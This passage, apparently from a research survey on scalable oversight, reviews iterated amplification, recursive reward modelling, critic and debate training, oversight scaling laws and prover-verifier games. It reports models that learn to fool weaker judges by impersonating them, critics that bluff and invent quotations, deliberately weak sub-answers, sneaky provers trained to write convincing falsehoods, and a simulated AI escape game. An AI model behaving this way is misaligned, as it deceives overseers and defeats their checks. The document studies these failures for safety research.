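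Repeated training also adds errors, because the model never copies the combined answers perfectly. Let δ be the share of questions on which the model fails to match the combined answer, and suppose a wrong answer to any of the five sub-questions makes the combined answer wrong. Each level's error rate is then at most five times the previous level's, plus δ. If the rate starts at δ, it can reach 781δ after four levels. Keeping the rate below 5% at that point requires δ to be under 0.0064%, or about one error in 15,600 answers.

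This limit holds even if the errors are correlated. But δ has to describe the sub-questions that people actually ask, and Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions must cover these as well as the questions the developer cares about. In their shuffling experiment, errors built up in the same way on a small scale. The model was always less accurate than the combined answers it copied, and those were slightly less accurate than the model's answers one level down.

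Redundancy greatly changes the chance of error. Suppose the five sub-questions are five ways of reaching the same conclusion, and the person goes with the majority. Three replies must then be wrong to change the result, so ρ, in the terms used for debate, falls from 5 to 5/3. The table shows the chance that the final answer is wrong after four levels.

| How the person combines five replies | 1% errors at the bottom only | 1% errors at every level |
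|---|---|---|
| Needs all five, independent errors | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| Majority vote, independent errors | practically 0% | 1.0% |
| Majority vote, errors that coincide as badly as possible | up to 7.7% | up to 17.8% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a 20-disk puzzle into more than a million single moves, sampled several answers for each move and chose among them by vote. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. But each move had one correct answer, and the errors were uncorrelated enough for voting to remove them. Copies of one model answering vaguer questions may all make the same mistake.

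Some questions are so sensitive to a single small error that training would probably never reveal it. Suppose people look for a factor of RSA-2048, the number from the debate example, by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, and the model answers "no factor here" every time. It is right about nearly all small ranges. For a larger range, the person combines two "no" answers into another "no", so the model matches its training target there too. A mismatch appears only when someone asks about a single number that is a factor, and random training questions would practically never include one. The training error would be close to zero even though the model's answer about the whole range was false. Low average error therefore does not by itself show that a model agrees with HCH, which is amplification's version of the obfuscated argument problem.

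Repeated copying could also pass on habits that don't show up as wrong answers. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that when models train on their predecessors' outputs, traits mostly persist or fade and rarely grow stronger. That makes runaway drift seem less likely, but a bad trait could still persist through to the final model.

### Voting among copies

Christiano proposed reliability amplification, also in 2016, to deal with accumulating errors. If an answer relies on ten copies of a model and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%. So each time the loop makes the model more capable, another step should make it more reliable.

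In the basic version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails 1% of the time, two or more of the three fail only about 0.03% of the time. A single bad copy is more common, so the benefit depends on whether the two good copies can recognise each other's proposals as good. If they can't, a random choice among the three leaves the failure rate at 1%.

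Christiano also described how this could fail. Good copies may not agree on a long plan, and after the first step the others may be unable to continue a plan that only one of them understands. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies can't agree, voting may never get the failure rate below 1%. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could sway the outcome. The discussion also takes time that each copy would otherwise spend on the problem, so making the system more reliable makes it somewhat less capable. Christiano thought it quite plausible, though far from certain, that the loop could gain more capability than it lost this way. If it couldn't, cascading failures might make the whole approach unworkable.

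One reply pointed out that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If the model usually fails on some questions, voting makes failure on them more likely. For example, if three independent copies are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority is wrong about 65% of the time. Christiano treated making such inputs rarer as a separate problem, security amplification. When someone later asked why researchers had stopped discussing it, one answer was that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents wouldn't necessarily behave well.

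In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more broadly that Christiano's replies often answered one difficulty in a way that seemed to worsen another. He could not see "any concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that worked. Reliability amplification makes this objection hard to dismiss, because voting works best on small questions with one clear answer, while the loop is most useful for other kinds of questions. The objection doesn't rule out a suitable arrangement, but nobody has yet tested one on realistic tasks.

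### Imitation and exploration hacking

A model can engage in exploration hacking only if its training depends on which answers it tries. With imitation, the developer supplies the target answer, and training pushes the model toward that answer even if the model would never have produced it.

The model can also hold back by giving the person weak replies to sub-questions. Those replies help determine the training target, so the combined answer will be weak too, and training may show little error. However, if sub-questions are always smaller than the question they came from, training on the smallest question where the model departs from HCH would expose the problem. The model's replies to that question's sub-questions all agree with HCH, so the combined answer does too, and the model's own answer fails to match it. As with RSA-2048, the difficulty is that the developer may never ask that question.

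Developers may also not want to stop at imitation. Christiano guessed early on that a model trained by imitation would probably fall short of what the underlying system could do, while one trained by reward could probably reach it. The 2018 paper also predicted that many important applications would derive a reward from the combined answers. A reward would help with reliability, since an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward by at most 0.01, and a model seeking high reward should still avoid seriously bad actions. But training by reward would bring exploration hacking back in full, and the model would again be rewarded for convincing its overseer of a falsehood.

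A developer could keep the loop running during deployment. In the 2018 experiments, each combined answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each of the two models, so checking and retraining on a sample of everyday questions might be feasible. These checks would catch cases where the model's direct answer differs from the answer a person reaches with its help, but they would miss any error that also appears in the model's answers to the sub-questions.

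## Recursive reward modelling and AI-assisted evaluation

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling as a way to extend ordinary human feedback to tasks that people can't judge alone. It works in rounds:

1. People rate work on a task they can evaluate unaided, and the developer uses their ratings to train a reward model and a first agent.
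2. The first agent helps people rate work on a harder task, for example by summarising long material or checking one part of it.
3. A reward model learns from these assisted ratings, and a second agent trains against it.
4. The second agent helps people rate something harder still.

One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each assistant has an easier task than writing a novel, and the developer also trains it with reward modelling.

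Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification. In amplification, though, the model copies answers that a person puts together, while in recursive reward modelling a person judges the answers and the agent can look for any answer that earns a good rating. The person doesn't need to know how to solve the problem, and the agent might find solutions that HCH, the ideal tree of human consultations, would never reach. But training by reward brings back persuasion and exploration hacking, two risks that imitation largely avoids.

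The best argument for the scheme is practical, since developers already train reward models on human ratings and would only have to add help for the raters. They can also test a reward model separately from the agent. Leike and colleagues reproduce results from nine Atari games in which the learned reward followed the true score closely in some games and poorly in others. They also report that when researchers froze one reward model and trained a new agent against it, the predicted score kept rising while the real score collapsed.

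### Is evaluating easier than producing?

Recursive reward modelling depends on Leike and colleagues' explicit assumption that, for many tasks people care about, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" can mean less labour, fewer insights or less computation.

Suppose an agent has to plan a round trip that visits each of 1,000 towns exactly once, using only existing roads. Anyone can check a proposed route by confirming that each town appears once and each road exists, but finding a route can take exponentially long with known methods. The assumption that evaluation is easier than generation therefore holds for this task.

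Suppose the agent answers that no such trip exists. This answer is one word long, but checking it may take as much work as solving the problem. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception to their assumption, but think it holds if the user asks for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. That works when the answer is yes, because the route serves as the explanation. When the answer is no, nobody knows how to write a short explanation for every map, and most computer scientists who study such problems doubt that one always exists. Safety questions often take this second form, as with the claim that a program has no backdoor, which is about everything in the code.

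Even where evaluating work is easier than producing it, that may not be enough. Training needs evaluations that stay reliable on whatever the agent learns to produce, which is a stronger requirement. The evaluations also have to cover every aspect of the work, since training doesn't constrain aspects that nobody rates. For example, if no assistant checks whether a novel's plot came from an existing book, copying a plot might be the easiest way to get a high score.

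Recent experiments with AI critics give mixed evidence on whether a weaker model can evaluate a stronger one. In *TraceForge* (2026), researchers trained a critic to tell real reasoning from generated reasoning, and at first assumed that a small critic could judge a larger generator. Within a few hundred training steps, the critic had learned shortcuts. It still did well on test examples but gave the generator nothing useful to learn from, so the researchers made the critic at least as large as the generator. By contrast, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that written criticism from weak models could improve stronger ones, though the useful critiques had to be separated from the rest. Training a strong model to maximise a weak critic's score is much riskier than having it learn from the critic's useful critiques.

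Another way to make evaluation easier is to let the evaluator look things up. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a grader that uses external tools to gather evidence before it judges a long answer, because graders often lack the knowledge to judge such answers from the text alone.

### Do helpers improve people's judgements?

Early work at OpenAI suggested that AI assistance can help people evaluate model outputs. In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that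 others had deliberately written to mislead.

These critics learned by imitating human critiques, so their training didn't reward misleading anyone. But when Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could name the flaw, they saw no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first. A model may therefore detect flaws that it doesn't report, so a critic's failure to report a flaw is weak evidence that an answer is sound. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues reported similar benefits for people reviewing AI-written code, but critics can also invent problems.

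If people can't judge an answer even with a critique, perhaps they can judge a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested this with 32 university graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level of critique, a participant read two people's solutions and then gave their own answer. At the second, a participant also read two first-level critiques, and so on. On school mathematics questions, accuracy was 66.3% for people working alone, 82.5% after the first level, 90.6% after the second and 93.8% after the third.

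More people contribute to each answer at higher levels, so some of this gain might come from the extra work. The researchers therefore compared the third level with a majority vote among seven people working alone, which took about the same effort and reached 85.9%. This is good evidence that reading critiques improves accuracy, but with 64 questions, the step from the second level to the third is only two more correct answers. On civil service exam questions, the second level reached 85.9%, and a vote among first-level critics that took similar effort reached 84.9%.

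The participants then judged AI-written answers and critiques for mathematics and English questions that most of them found too hard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions and AI model | AI's first answers | People alone | People, first level | People, second level | People, third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
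| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People with the AI's output did better than either people or the AI alone, except in one case at the second level. But accuracy fell between the second and third levels in three of the four rows. The results give little reason to think that people could keep adding levels as AI systems improve.

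AI models were much worse at the same exercise. On harder questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters gave the right answer 55.5% of the time after reading one right and one wrong solution, but only 1.1% of the time when both solutions were wrong. These models are weak by current standards, and Wen, Lou and colleagues had not trained them as critics.

Newer models can be useful critics under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI judges decide whether stronger models had solved coding and logic problems. They tested five pairs of models, with and without a critic. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points. Judges accepted wrong answers less often, and a single critique gave most of the benefit.

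In the other two pairs, the critic had no effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less once a critic had given an opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the drop in checking seems likely to affect people too, since a busy reviewer with a confident assistant may stop checking.

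### What the helper is rewarded for

Unlike the experiments above, recursive reward modelling trains a helper on how evaluators react to it, so a safety case would need to show that honest help earns the most reward. Leike and colleagues did not prove this, and wrote that there was "a dire lack" of theoretical guarantees for deep neural networks in general. A later proof concerns which problems an idealised version of the scheme could solve, but nobody appears to have proved that honesty is the best strategy for a helper with realistic computing power.

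Leike and colleagues suggested how a safety argument might work, similar to a proof by induction. If the first agent is trustworthy, it helps people judge the second agent correctly, which makes the second trustworthy, and so on. Each step depends on whether training has made the helper honest, and that depends on what the helper is rewarded for.

The simplest choice is to reward the helper when the evaluator accepts what it says. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a critic this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker, frozen model judged whether each solution was correct. The solver received more reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic when the judge rejected it.

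The critic improved training overall. Without it, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

But the reward did not make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. After training, it objected to nearly everything and quibbled over wording, as did a critic told to attack. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic bluffed and made up quotations. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think the players will probably end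 up fooling the judge unless developers restrict them.

They also tried using known correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. Progress was slow, even though the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when they trained it as the judge. Convincing a weaker judge of the correct answer appears to be quite a different skill from knowing it.

A developer can instead reward the helper for flaws that a checker later confirms. Suppose the helper earns 1 point for each confirmed flaw, loses *c* points for each rejected one and earns nothing for staying silent. Let *t* be the chance that the checker confirms a genuine flaw and *f* the chance that it confirms an invented one. On average, reporting a genuine flaw earns *t* − *c*(1 − *t*), and inventing one earns *f* − *c*(1 − *f*). Honesty is the best strategy if the first figure is positive and the second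 negative, so *c* must be between *f*/(1 − *f*) and *t*/(1 − *t*).

With *t* at 90% and *f* at 60%, any penalty between 1.5 and 9 points works, so the checker can be fairly unreliable, provided it confirms real flaws more often than invented ones. But *f* must be the rate for the most convincing flaw the helper could invent, and *t* the rate for the real flaw that is hardest to demonstrate. If the checker would accept the best invention 95% of the time and a subtle real flaw only 30% of the time, any penalty large enough to deter the invention would also deter the helper from reporting the real flaw. And with an obfuscated argument, the helper can't point to the flaw, so it gets no reward for suspecting that one exists.

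Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this kind in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a model that checks mathematical proofs. At first they rewarded the checker only for predicting the scores that experts gave, but it could earn the full reward by predicting a low score and inventing the reasons. They therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and made the checker's reward depend on both. The average quality of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The second model also produced these quality ratings, so the improvement partly shows that the checker had learned to earn high ratings from it.

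In the last two training rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human scoring of new proofs with repeated checks by these models. If no check found a flaw that held up, they labelled the proof correct. In their quality checks, the labels agreed well with expert opinion. This rule seems reasonable for competition mathematics, since experts can follow a proof once it is written. On work where no checker could find the flaw in a false argument, the same rule would label the argument correct.

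Some researchers reward the helper for results instead of relying on a checker's opinion. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) rewarded a critic more when another model succeeded at a task after reading its advice. On short tasks, such a critic may learn to solve the problem itself and tell the other model to copy the solution. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trained a model to write its own grading criteria by comparing the resulting rankings with verified outcomes, and this worked better than using an AI judge directly. Both methods need a trustworthy measure of success, which developers lack on the tasks that need scalable oversight.

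### How errors pass from round to round

Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes by one helper would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. As a simple illustration, suppose people mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and always do so correctly when the help they receive is correct. Let *e* be the share of evaluations in which the help is wrong.

A model that always answers correctly will then pass at least 1 − *e* of the time. A model that gives wrong answers on a share *w* of questions can pass at most 1 − *w* + *e* of the time, because its wrong answers pass only when the help fails. If training ends within *g* of the best achievable pass rate, *w* is at most 2*e* + *g*. The factor of 2 appears because bad help can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one.

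This model then becomes the next helper, and its error rate becomes the new *e*. If people judge the first round without help, the error rate is at most *g* after that round and at most 31*g* after four more. Keeping that limit below 5% requires *g* to be below about 0.16%, which is demanding but perhaps not hopeless. If each evaluation instead needs five pieces of help, all of which must be right, the limit after four more rounds is 11,111*g*, and *g* must be below about 0.00045%. Leike and colleagues suggest reducing errors by using several agents together or by training agents to look for mistakes.

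This calculation also assumes that the helper is as reliable on the new model's answers as it was on its own training tasks. Training makes this less likely, because it rewards the new model for finding answers on which the helper fails. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a frozen critic worked no better than using no critic. This is evidence against the simplest version of recursive reward modelling, in which the developer finishes training one agent before using it to help train the next. Leike and colleagues thought it might make more sense in practice to train all the agents together.

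The reward model needs updating too. It can score everyday work during deployment with little effort, but if the developer keeps training the system against a frozen copy, the system can learn to exploit it, as the Atari agent did. A safety case that relies on online training during deployment would therefore need people to keep supplying new AI-assisted ratings.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) took a more empirical approach to chains of overseers in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it, and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating in a game is *D* points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of 400 points gives about 9%. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's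 general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences.

In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to work, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes the capability gap at each step smaller but creates more chances to fail, and the best number of steps depends on the oversight game.

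Using the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

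Debate looks much safer than the others, but a judge picking sides at random would be right half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

These figures come from curves fitted to particular models, which Engels and colleagues had instructed to deceive. A model trained to defeat a specific overseer could do much better than the curve predicts. An error bound has to cover any strategy that training might produce, including ones no existing model has tried. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps of oversight and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. If every model in a chain had the same blind spot, one deception could get past all of them.

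## Prover-verifier training for checkable outputs

Prover-verifier training includes attempts to fool the overseer. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, is given one of two roles for each problem. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that convince it. When the sneaky prover finds a trick that works, the developer adds examples of it to the verifier's training data. The helpful prover has to write solutions that a small model trained to catch such tricks can check.

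### The original game

The first version had one prover and no roles. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, rewarded the verifier for answering yes-or-no questions correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the truth. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no. The idea comes from interactive proofs, a topic in computer science in which a weak but trusted checker questions a powerful prover that it can't trust. A good verifier has two properties:

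- Completeness: some prover can convince it of every true claim.
- Soundness: no prover can convince it of a false claim.

In one toy experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of it. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus. If there wasn't one, it sent the location of whatever looked most like one, and the verifier learned to reject that. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would fool it, with almost no success. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim in the same test.

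They tested frozen verifiers because high accuracy during training can be misleading. A verifier may have learned to spot some accidental habit that gives away a lying prover, without checking the claim.

The result also depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analysed eight possible orders, which lead to four outcomes:

| Order | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
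| The verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the problem | The verifier is complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the problem | The verifier may be complete and sound, or may ignore the prover entirely |
| The prover commits first, then the verifier, then they see the problem | The prover gives the verifier no useful information |
| The verifier sees the problem and its answer before committing | The verifier gives the answer without checking anything |

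When the prover goes first, any informative message it sends helps the verifier reject false claims. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, a strategy Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

In prover-estimator debate, the order is reversed and the prover commits first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need this order because they construct the honest estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which works only once the prover is fixed. The estimator therefore has to work only against that prover, whereas the verifier needs a rule that works against every prover, including ones it has never faced. Such a rule is harder to achieve, but more useful to a developer who wants to train a verifier once and rely on it afterwards.

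### Kirchner's theorem

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the game to problems where the prover has to find the answer as well as defend it, and added the helpful and sneaky roles.

Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1. Let *c* be 1 if the solution's final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The players then receive these rewards, averaged over problems and over the two roles:

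- The verifier gets −*l*(*v*, *c*), where *l* is a penalty that is zero only when *v* equals *c*.
- The prover gets *r*(*v*, *q*). In the helpful role *q* is *c*, and in the sneaky role it is 1 − *c*, so *q* is 1 whenever the solution suits the role.

The function *r* must give any solution that suits the prover's role a higher reward than any solution that doesn't, and among suitable solutions, it must give a higher reward to those the verifier scores higher. For example, the reward could be the verifier's score for a suitable solution and −1 for any other. A helpful prover would then receive 0.6 for a correct solution with a score of 0.6, but −1 for an incorrect solution with a score of 0.9. A sneaky prover would receive 0.9 for that incorrect solution.

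Completeness here means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and always gets a score of 1. Soundness means that every wrong solution any prover could write gets a score of 0. Kirchner and colleagues proved that both properties hold exactly when the players are in a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier.

One half of the proof assumes a complete and sound verifier. The helpful prover already gives correct solutions and earns the maximum score. The sneaky prover scores 0 for any incorrect solution and would score even less for a correct one. Since the verifier also makes no mistakes, no player can gain by changing strategy.

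The other half of the argument starts from an equilibrium, where the verifier scores the solutions it receives without error. If the helpful prover were wrong on some problem, it could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution. If some wrong solution had a score above 0, the sneaky prover could increase its reward by switching to it. Neither can be true in equilibrium, so the verifier must be complete and sound.

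This last step requires that the sneaky prover can produce any wrong solution that would fool the verifier. The theorem therefore assumes that a prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. A language model can represent only some of these mappings, and its outputs are partly random. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently.

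The proof also assumes that an error-free verifier is possible, which Anil and colleagues state explicitly for their version. Obfuscated arguments make this doubtful on hard problems. If a small model can't tell a false argument of this kind from an honest one, it has to accept both or reject both. It can then be complete and sound only if the honest prover has another argument that is easier to check.

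### Both rewards need the right answer

The most serious difficulty for a safety case is that both reward functions depend on *c*, a ground-truth label, so the developer must already know the right answer to every training problem. The theorem therefore assumes the signal that scalable oversight is supposed to provide.

The helpful prover's honesty also comes mostly from the labels. It gets a higher reward for any right answer than for any wrong one, so honesty would be its best strategy even if the verifier were useless. The game's contribution is that a weaker reader can check the answers. Prover-verifier training therefore has an honest-equilibrium result, but only for problems on which the developer could have trained the model directly for correctness.

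### The price of legibility

The 2024 experiments show why a developer with labels for correct answers might still want the prover-verifier game. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained GPT-4-family models on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions.

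The game largely avoided this problem. Kirchner and colleagues ran several rounds with a verifier that used about a thousandth of the prover's training computation, retraining it each time on solutions from earlier provers. They then collected about 16,000 judgements from 75 people, again with 45 seconds per solution. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the prover had become considerably more accurate. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

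Results were similar for verifiers with about 0.1% to 1.6% of the prover's computation, but with 0.01%, training became unstable and the prover wrote poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

The reward that worked best in practice violated the theorem's conditions. It gave −1 to any solution with a below-average score, even a correct one. A wrong solution with a score 0.5 above average got only −0.5 in the helpful role, so a wrong solution could get a higher reward than a correct one if it was more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues tried another reward that was closer to the theorem, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise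 which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could still tell the two provers apart late in training.

The game also produces a model that is skilled at deception. In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so deploying the helpful one would mean deploying a model that had been trained to write subtle falsehoods.

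Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove the tax by dividing the prover's job. They first trained a solver only for correctness and then fixed it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator argued for wrong answers. Using small, older models and grade-school mathematics again, they measured accuracy on 1,024 test problems:

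| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained by a method similar to Kirchner's | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy. Kim and Lee caution that part of the older method's accuracy loss may have occurred because their version of it didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people could check the translations. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than Kirchner and colleagues' human trials.

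Kim and Lee's equilibrium theorem also guarantees less about the answers. It shows that the translator repeats the solver's answer and that the verifier accepts only right answers. The solver was wrong on 43% of problems, and a faithful translator repeats those mistakes, so the user has to rely on the verifier to reject them. Training still used labels throughout. Kim and Lee even gave the sneaky translator the right answer so that it could avoid it.

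### Doing without labels

The simplest hope is that legibility will transfer. A developer would train the model with the prover-verifier game on problems with known answers and expect it to keep writing honest, checkable solutions to problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues think that training on many subjects might make this work, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this idea. For now, this is the same hope that Pfau said developers already rely on.

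It would help to have a proof that a verifier trained on labelled examples will reject bad arguments of kinds it hasn't seen. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows that a modest number of examples is enough for such a guarantee if each problem has only a few acceptable proofs. Otherwise, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of possible verifiers. A verifier with 40 yes-or-no settings has about a trillion possible versions, and real models have vastly more. This is a worst-case result, so ordinary training may do much better, but a safety case would need some argument that it does.

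Another option is to reward the prover only for convincing the verifier, without using the labels. Kirchner and colleagues tried this, but still used labels to train the verifier. In each round, the prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier, and they stopped when its accuracy on the training problems fell below 20%. They then retrained the verifier on the prover's right and wrong solutions and started again.

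The verifiers generally took longer to exploit in later rounds, and some of the larger ones lasted a full 8,000 training steps. But they did not consistently become more resistant to other kinds of attack. People also didn't get noticeably better at judging the solutions, though the human data came from the same flawed pilot. So repeated attacks can improve a verifier even when the prover's reward uses no labels, but the developer still needs labels to teach the verifier which convincing solutions were wrong.

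Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier could learn without labels from whether answers are consistent or convincing. Neither signal would expose a mistake that a model makes every time and justifies convincingly.

On some problems, an exact checker can replace the labels. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) uses language models to find proofs and write them in a formal language, which a proof assistant then checks. When a model makes a mistake, the result is usually no proof rather than a false one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Self-proving models also use a fixed checking program instead of a learned verifier. These methods work only where someone can write down exactly what counts as a valid proof, which excludes questions such as whether a research plan is promising.

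Recent work on less formal questions has dropped training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one off-the-shelf model question another and treats an answer as reliable if it survives the questioning. The method needs no labels during the exchange but has no formal guarantee. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) examined it on two sets of difficult questions. The answers that survived were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

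Zhang and colleagues also proved an error bound for a person who reviews a model's claim through a series of small checks. The person accepts the claim only if it passes enough checks, and the bound holds for each claim separately, however the model responds. But someone must first establish how often a false claim would pass each check.

Mathematics can sometimes limit how often a wrong answer passes a check. To check the product of two large matrices, a reviewer can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes five independent checks at most about 3% of the time. But the reviewer has to do the arithmetic correctly, and every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If each check is done correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes all five only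 about 90% of the time.

Nobody has a comparable figure for a question like "Is there a flaw in this research plan?" Without one, the bound gives no information about how often a reviewer would accept a bad plan. The bound applies to the review of finished answers, so it would not by itself show that training had made a model honest.

### From a perfect verifier to an error rate

Kirchner's theorem describes a verifier that never makes a mistake, but a safety case must account for one that sometimes does. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the original guarantee from Anil and colleagues fails once errors are possible, so the game's equilibria may include poor proof systems and exclude good ones.

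One problem is that the verifier is trained to do well on average. Suppose one verifier is wrong 10% of the time on every problem, while another is right on 99% of problems and almost always wrong on the rest. The second has the lower average error, but a prover that can choose where to lie can exploit the problems where it fails, and repeating its checks won't help there. Repeating the first verifier's checks can make errors very rare on every problem, provided the errors are independent.

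Hammond and Adam-Day therefore judge the verifier by the problem on which it does worst. They also let it question the prover over many rounds instead of reading a single message. They prove that, in this setup, the players have a valid proof system exactly when they are in an approximate equilibrium led by the verifier. "Valid" here means that the highest error rates on true and false claims add up to less than 1, so repeated checks can reduce both.

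The result is closer to what a safety case needs, but training for the worst case is difficult. Hammond and Adam-Day give the verifier a set of labelled examples, and its worst result on those may not be its worst result overall. If a verifier got 10,000 randomly chosen problems right, a developer could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of similar problems, but it could still fail every time on a few of them. Hammond and Adam-Day describe conditions under which good average performance would imply good worst-case performance, but these don't always hold.

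Hammond and Adam-Day also tested the method on computer programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. A verifier that questioned the prover was around 11% more accurate than one trained alone. Some of this gain may come from the training method, because replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true label during training also made the lone verifier much more accurate. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that people should not yet treat this kind of work as a guarantee of safety.

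An error bound for prover-verifier training would require limits on both the wrong solutions the verifier would accept and the prover's shortfall from the best possible reward. Suppose a prover earns 1 point whenever the verifier accepts its solution, with no labels in its reward, and that every problem has a right solution the verifier would accept. Let *s* be the share of problems for which the prover could find a wrong solution that the verifier would also accept. If training ends within *g* of the best possible reward, the verifier rejects at most a share *g* of the prover's solutions. The prover is then wrong on at most *s* + *g* of problems, or 5% if *s* is 3% and *g* is 2%.

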